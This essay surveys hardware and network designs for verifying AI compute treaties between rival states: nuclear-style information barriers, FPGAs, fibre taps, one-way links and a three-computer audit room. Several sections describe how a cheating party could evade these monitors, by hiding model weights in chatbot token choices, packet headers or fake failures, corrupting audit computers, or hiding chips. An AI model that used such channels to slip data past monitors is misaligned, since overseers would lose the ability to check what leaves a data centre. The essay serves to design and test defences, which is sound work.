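Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem since the 1990s. An inspector can measure radiation to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or a red light.

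Whichever side builds the device, the other has reason to distrust it. The host worries that its electronics will record the secret measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged its light to turn green. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later developed one together.

In one approach, the host supplies several identical units. The inspector chooses one at random for the measurement and takes others home to dismantle. The unit that measured the warhead stays with the host, since it may have stored secrets. Suppose the host supplies ten units, five of them rigged, and the inspector dismantles only one of the nine not used. The chance that the inspector uses a rigged unit and dismantles a good one is 5/10 × 5/9, or 28%. If the inspector dismantles all nine, the host escapes detection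 only if it rigged a single unit and the inspector chose that one for the measurement, which has a 10% chance. As with chips, this works only if the inspector would recognise a rigged unit.

Another approach is to make the electronics simple enough to examine completely. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed building an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. It has only about 3,500 transistors, and they are large enough to see with an ordinary microscope. Old chips also have the advantage that their makers are unlikely to have planned for their use in a warhead inspection.

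A 6502 is fast enough for a radiation measurement but not for monitoring an AI cluster. It runs at about a million clock cycles per second, and a 100-gigabit network link delivers 12,500 bytes in each cycle. The chip could still do small jobs, such as comparing two hashes and turning on a light if they differ.

Cankaya concludes that three decades of work on nuclear verification produced no mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". If inspectors find no flaw, they may only have looked in the wrong place. AI monitoring is easier in one respect, because a monitor that handles only hashes has less to leak, whereas a single leaked measurement could reveal a warhead's design. But AI monitors need far more complicated electronics, which are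 harder for inspectors to check.

### FPGAs

An FPGA lets the buyer avoid trusting the foundry with a finished monitor. The foundry makes a chip with a grid of general-purpose logic blocks, and the buyer later loads a file called a bitstream that turns the grid into a particular circuit. The foundry doesn't know during manufacture where the buyer will put the operation counter or the signature check.

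Suppose the grid has 1,000 regions and the foundry has hidden a trojan in one of them. If the critical circuit occupies ten regions and the buyer chooses them at random, the chance that one of them contains the trojan is 1%. The buyer can also place the circuit in different regions on each monitoring device, so a trojan that affects one device will probably miss the others. This doesn't protect the fixed parts of the chip, such as the circuits that load the bitstream or handle network connections, because the foundry knows where those are.

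Parties can also replace or inspect the circuit without making a new chip. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so they reload it from separate memory at every start. Each party can keep its own copy of the bitstream and compare hashes. Cankaya proposes FPGAs for devices that hash network traffic, a task simple enough to need no software. He notes that FPGAs with specially protected supply chains already exist for uses such as air-defence networks, but that protecting a processor's supply chain well enough for even one country's security agencies takes years.

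The bitstream raises the compiler problem again, because an auditor who has read the circuit description can't easily tell whether the bitstream matches it. The vendor's design software produces the bitstream, usually in a format that is a trade secret. Karadağ and colleagues found only two publications on FPGA reverse engineering that released working code. Several papers reported perfect results after very small tests, and one that claimed 100% accuracy had tested a 3-bit adder. Karadağ and colleagues consider the open-source projects Project X-Ray and IceStorm the only usable public tools for turning a bitstream back into a netlist, and neither fully supports the chips it targets.

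A designer can reduce this problem by choosing an older, smaller FPGA that open-source software supports. Both parties can then compile the design software themselves, check its compiler with Wheeler's method and produce identical bitstreams. However, the best-documented FPGAs are too slow for the fastest links in an AI data centre.

An FPGA is also easier for an on-site attacker to alter than a fixed chip, since replacing the bitstream changes the circuit. Most modern FPGAs can encrypt and authenticate their bitstreams, but Karadağ and colleagues cite attacks that defeated these protections by measuring power use, reading keys with optical equipment or exploiting design bugs. A verifier that installs an FPGA in the prover's building therefore has to guard the memory that holds the bitstream as carefully as it guards the chip.

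## Doing without a chip that both sides trust

Rival states have no accepted way to show each other that a complex chip is free of backdoors. Several designs from 2026 avoid the problem by letting each side use processors that only it trusts and checking one side's processors against the other's. Both sides have to trust only much simpler parts, such as pieces of optical fibre.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlined a scheme that needed a data centre verified by both sides. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, recalls in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* a design that relied on trusted network taps, which copy the traffic on a network link. In June 2026 Cankaya published a working paper describing a design that needs neither.

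### One request from tap to verdict

Suppose a Chinese company runs a chatbot and the United States is the verifier. The company's AI chips are in pods of a few hundred, and each pod has one monitored link to the outside world. Customers' questions and the chatbot's replies all travel over this link.

The verifier supplies a tap for the link. The tap receives the question mixed with other customers' messages, file transfers and administrators' commands, and does not separate them. It hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hashes out on an optical fibre. This takes so little logic that engineers can build the tap from fixed circuits with no software, which leaves an attacker very little to exploit.

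A splitter on the fibre gives both sides the same hashes. The company has its own copy of the traffic, so it can compute the expected hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap adds no timestamps, because it could hide data in their last digits, so each side records when each hash arrives. The company also stores the traffic and writes a manifest that lists the hashes belonging to each request.

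Weeks later, the verifier picks some of these hashes at random and sends its challenge to an audit room inside the company's site. The company must supply the matching traffic, the manifest entries and whatever else is needed to repeat the computation, such as the model's weights and the batch size. The room contains at least three computers with different software and separate supply chains. One comes from the company, one from the verifier and one from a third party.

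Splitters deliver the same data to all three computers. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes, reassembles the question and reply, and reruns the model, using an untrusted AI chip as the executor for the heavy arithmetic. Each computer then applies the treaty's rule, for example that the model must be on an approved list. A verdict leaves the room only if all three computers agree on it. If every check passes, the message may contain only the hashes the verifier asked about.

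If the computers disagree, no output is released and the parties investigate, though Cankaya doesn't say how. This is a serious gap, because the company could program its own computer to disagree whenever the correct verdict was "violation", making every violation look like a technical dispute. The parties could use Verde's method of recomputing only the first operation where two computers differ.

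### Splitters, one-way links and regenerated signals

The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused side by side, so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. It has no transistors, memory or power supply, so nobody can program it to misbehave on a certain date or after a secret signal. An inspector can examine the join under a microscope. If that isn't enough, Cankaya suggests making the parts easy to swap, so that either side can remove one at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

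The electronics at the ends of the fibre are much harder to inspect. A fast optical receiver uses a digital signal processor to turn light into bits, and that processor could contain a backdoor. Each side therefore treats the other's transmitters and receivers as hostile.

The verifier's challenges enter the audit room over a one-way link, also called a data diode. The link has a laser only at the verifier's end and a detector only at the room's end. An optical isolator between them lets light through in only one direction. The company can put splitters on both sides of the isolator to watch for light travelling the wrong way. Without these precautions, the verifier's computer might send the company's model weights out over the same link.

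A splitter lets the company see which bits the tap sends, but the tap could also hide data in tiny changes of wavelength or in the exact moment it sends each hash. The company therefore adds a device that converts the light into an electrical signal, then sends the same bits with a new laser at regular or random times. This removes anything hidden in the original light or its timing. The company could use this device to alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's tap for comparison.

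| Part | Supplied by | What it could do if dishonest | How the other side would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing chip in the tap | Verifier | Send secrets along with the hashes | The prover recomputes the hashes |
| Signal regenerator | Prover | Alter or drop hashes | The verifier compares the signal before and after |
| Computers in the audit room | One each from the prover, the verifier and a third party | Give a false verdict | The other computers give a different one |
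| Splitters and one-way links | Either side | Send light along the wrong path | Both sides inspect them |

The prover could also hide messages in the headers of its outgoing packets. The sender can fill some header fields more or less freely, such as the starting sequence number of a connection, and the tap would miss messages there because it hashes only the packet's contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a Secure Gateway Device that overwrites these fields.

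The new values have to be unpredictable, because outsiders could otherwise hijack connections, and neither side can be allowed to control them. Each side's device therefore picks random bits and hands over a hash of them. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their bits and combine them with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If one side picked 1011 and the other 0110, the gateway uses 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side picked at random, and both sides can check through splitters that the gateway used it.

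### How much the outputs can hide

Even with clean headers and correct hashes, a prover can hide data in the chatbot's replies, such as the weights of a model it has secretly trained in the monitored data centre. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of roughly 150,000, so an unchecked reply can carry up to 17 bits per token.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to limit how much hidden information the prover can send in its outputs. The verifier supplies an interlock that records commitments to all the traffic, and then challenges randomly selected outputs. For each one, the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts the output well. The prover can't hide a message in a token if the computation allows only that token, but it can send one bit by choosing between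 two equally likely tokens.

The proposal offers three ways to repeat the computation without exposing the prover's data. The prover can use its own hardware inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, which is meant to keep outside help from getting in. The verifier can use its own hardware inside an enclosure that the prover controls, which is meant to keep secrets from getting out. Finally, the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof.

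Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a replay check of this kind that allows for rounding differences between machines. From their results, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a prover could still hide about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to

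200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

The table compares this with other ways of getting a one-terabyte model out of the same data centre.

| Hidden channel | Capacity | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that nobody checks | 6.8 billion bits per second | 20 minutes |
| Replies checked with a tolerance for rounding | 40 million bits per second | 2.3 days |
| Radio, sound and power lines, if jamming and filters hold them to this rate | 1,000 bits per second | 250 years |
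| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day | 22 million years |

The figures for replies assume that every GPU is busy answering and that the prover controls every answer, so a real leak would probably be slower. Bit-exact replay could bring the leak close to zero, since the 0.1 bits come from the tolerance for rounding. Until verifiers use it, replies are by far the largest leak in the design.

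The last row assumes 96 failures a day, in line with Meta's experience training Llama 3. The prover can send about 13 bits with each fake failure by choosing which of up to 8,000 tokens to stop at. The gateway could make this channel less reliable by adding fake failures of its own.

A slow channel can still matter if the secret is short. The answer to a research question might fit into 300 characters, which take about two and a half seconds to send at 1,000 bits per second. The prover has the same worry about the verifier's computers in the audit room, because they handle the prover's code and data. At the same 1,000 bits per second, those computers could leak a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method in 80 seconds. Cankaya therefore wants much stricter isolation for the audit room, which is practical because the room may need only three racks.

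The hashes can also leak the text they cover. If each hash covered a single token in a standard message format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible messages and find the one that matches. One specialised chip could guess ordinary text up to about seven tokens long within a month. Hashing at least ten tokens or 100 packets together prevents this.

A prover might also run hidden work and keep the results inside the pod until it can get them out. The verifier can make this harder by filling the pod's memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen parts of it. If the pod answers correctly and quickly enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for working memory but hours for solid-state drives.

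Power readings could provide another check, although no verifier can do this today. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* suggests that the verifier rerun the declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy that work needs, then look for unexplained consumption at the prover's site. Differences in firmware and cooling would make the comparison less precise, and the prover could choose number formats that make hidden work use less energy.

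### Costs, and the harder case of training

Taps are cheapest at the edge of the data centre, where relatively little traffic passes. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps there would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's cost, compared with 0.2% to 1.5% for optical taps on the fast links inside. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The German exchange has 60 devices that copy and timestamp its network traffic.

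Storing the traffic is affordable too. On pessimistic assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would send out 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the data centre's cost, and compression or more efficient message formats would greatly reduce the storage needed.

Training is harder to monitor than inference because a large training run constantly exchanges data between pods, while a pod can run inference on its own. The verifier must either draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the internal links, where it could probably record only random samples. Many of the shortest links are copper, which passive splitters don't work on. A tap there has to receive and resend the signal, which adds delay and requires help from the companies that make the switches or signal-boosting chips.

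A verifier that only needs to rule out large-scale training may be able to avoid much of this. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference naturally divides into separate compartments, but frontier training can't be divided this way. A reply depends on a fixed model and perhaps a few megabytes of input. A training step also depends on the weights and optimizer state produced by earlier steps, which take up ten terabytes or more for a trillion-parameter model. If the prover can show that every output follows from a fixed model and a small input, the verifier doesn't need to know what the model is.

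### Different makers and shared flaws

The three computers in the audit room are much safer than one only if the same attack can't defeat several of them. Suppose a cheating prover wants a false "pass". Its own computer will cooperate, so it has to corrupt the verifier's and the third party's. If it has a 10% chance with each, and the two are independent, it succeeds 1% of the time. Now add a 2% chance that the two machines share a flaw that defeats both at once. The chance of success becomes

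0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 3%

Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. A fourth computer with the same 10% chance of corruption would reduce the risk from independent corruption to 0.1%, but the total would stay above 2% if it had the flaw too. Beyond the first few computers, the parties reduce the risk more by making the computers less alike than by adding another.

The result also depends on requiring all three computers to agree. Under a majority vote, the prover would need to corrupt only one of the other two, and it would have a 19% chance of doing so even without a shared flaw.

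These odds assume the verifier has picked a false record. If the verifier has a 95% chance of picking one, the overall chance of catching the prover is about 92%.

Cankaya cites N-variant systems as a precedent. These run deliberately different versions of a program on the same input and withhold the output until the results match. For example, two copies of a program can use memory addresses that never overlap. An attack that depends on a particular address can then work on only one copy, and the other will crash or give a different result. This protection follows from the design, but it covers only attacks that depend on a particular address.

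Giving the work to separate teams is a weaker protection. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of the same program independently. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Computers in an audit room could share flaws through a common foundry, design tool or software library. They must also follow the same specification to produce identical verdicts, and a mistake in it would affect all of them.

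Designers can use the same idea on a smaller scale inside a flexHEG enclosure. Each accelerator would have several guarantee processors from different makers, and the verifier would accept a claim only if all of them had signed it. The verifier can check the signatures on its own computer, so neither side has to trust a chip to count them. But all the processors would take their measurements from the same accelerator, so if its operation counter gave a false count, they would all sign a false claim.

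Protecting the prover's secrets is harder in this on-device form because every guarantee processor handles the prover's data and could leak it. The prover would have to inspect or regenerate everything the others sent out, in a space much smaller than an audit room.

Existing prototypes test only parts of this. SAFER PATH, an earlier design for computing safely on processors that might contain trojans, calls for physically different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA. TrustGuard puts a small "sentry" between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic before releasing any output. It took only 3,543 lines of circuit description, so formal verification looks feasible, but it still has to be a chip that its user trusts.

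### What both sides still rely on

Removing the jointly trusted chip leaves several other things that both sides need to get right:

- Guards and cameras have to show who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Otherwise the prover could replace a tap. Cankaya suggests inspection teams from different backgrounds who watch each other.
- The enclosure has to block radio, sound and signals on the power lines well enough that the prover can't get useful amounts of data around the tap.
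- The cabling has to match the agreed plan. A tap reveals nothing about a second fibre that bypasses it.
- The hash function has to remain secure, or the prover could show the audit room an innocent file in place of a forbidden one.
- The census of chips has to be complete, because taps monitor only the sites where somebody has installed them.

Physical security matters more here than in a scheme based on sealed chips, because the design has to work even if seals and hardware keys fail. The site must also admit foreign equipment and inspectors, which a military data centre may refuse.

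### Hidden data centres

A state could accept taps in all its declared data centres and train a forbidden model somewhere else. Improving the taps or the audit room would not help detect this, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly leaves undeclared computing power out of scope.

A chip census could miss many smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million NVIDIA H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Investigators can document only some of this smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That would be around 450 GPUs at $30,000 each.

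These chips are missing from American records, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are and could declare them under a treaty. The United States would then have to judge whether the declaration was complete, with little independent evidence about the chips it had never traced.

Supporters of an agreement are more optimistic about finding chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to move almost all their AI chips to sites that the other can inspect. The project estimates that customer records and the size of data centres would let the two states find 98.5% of existing chips.

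The remaining 1.5% could still be a large number of chips. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 1.5% would be 300,000. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, together they could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in under three hours, and 10^26 in about ten days. Hidden chips would probably be scattered over many sites, which would slow them down, but even a hundredth of them could reach 10^24 in under ten days.

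The objection therefore rules out relying on taps alone to enforce a limit as low as 10^24. It is weaker if the aim is to stop a state from secretly keeping up with the largest projects. A state that has hidden 1.5% of its chips would need 67 days on those chips alone to do what all its chips could do in one. If the other 98.5% are monitored, the hidden chips are the main remaining way to compute in secret, so inspectors and intelligence agencies can concentrate on finding them.

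### What nobody has built or tested

The complete system has been designed but not built, and Cankaya calls the paper a working draft. Splitters, one-way links, hashing circuits and network taps are all commercially available or well tested, but no published test has combined them with an audit room in which three distrustful parties check one another's computers.

The Secure Gateway Device is closer to a prototype, but it has run only as a simulation in Python, at about 39 million bits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have cleaned packet headers at that speed with a reprogrammed network switch, but the user had to trust the switch. Nobody has built a version with the logic fixed in an FPGA. The designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

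Several practical problems also remain. The audit room's power supply could carry signals out, and whoever installs the computers could tamper with them. The room needs an alarm for when two computers disagree, one that neither side can suppress or use to send secrets. Engineers still have to find out whether passive splitters leave enough light for the fastest links inside a cluster. To cover individual servers, the memory check must distinguish data in one server's memory from data in the server next to it by timing alone, and researchers haven't shown that it can.

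Rules about how people use AI would be harder to check than a list of approved models. Cankaya suggests that language models in the audit room could check for forbidden uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. But these models will sometimes flag innocent requests. With a million checks a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the parties would have a thousand false alarms to resolve every day, and a cheating prover could hope that its violations would be mistaken for false alarms too.

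Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A is one to two years from ready. Cankaya wants a system that the parties could install within weeks or months of an agreement, which is realistic only if someone builds the prototypes and tries to break them before the agreement is made.
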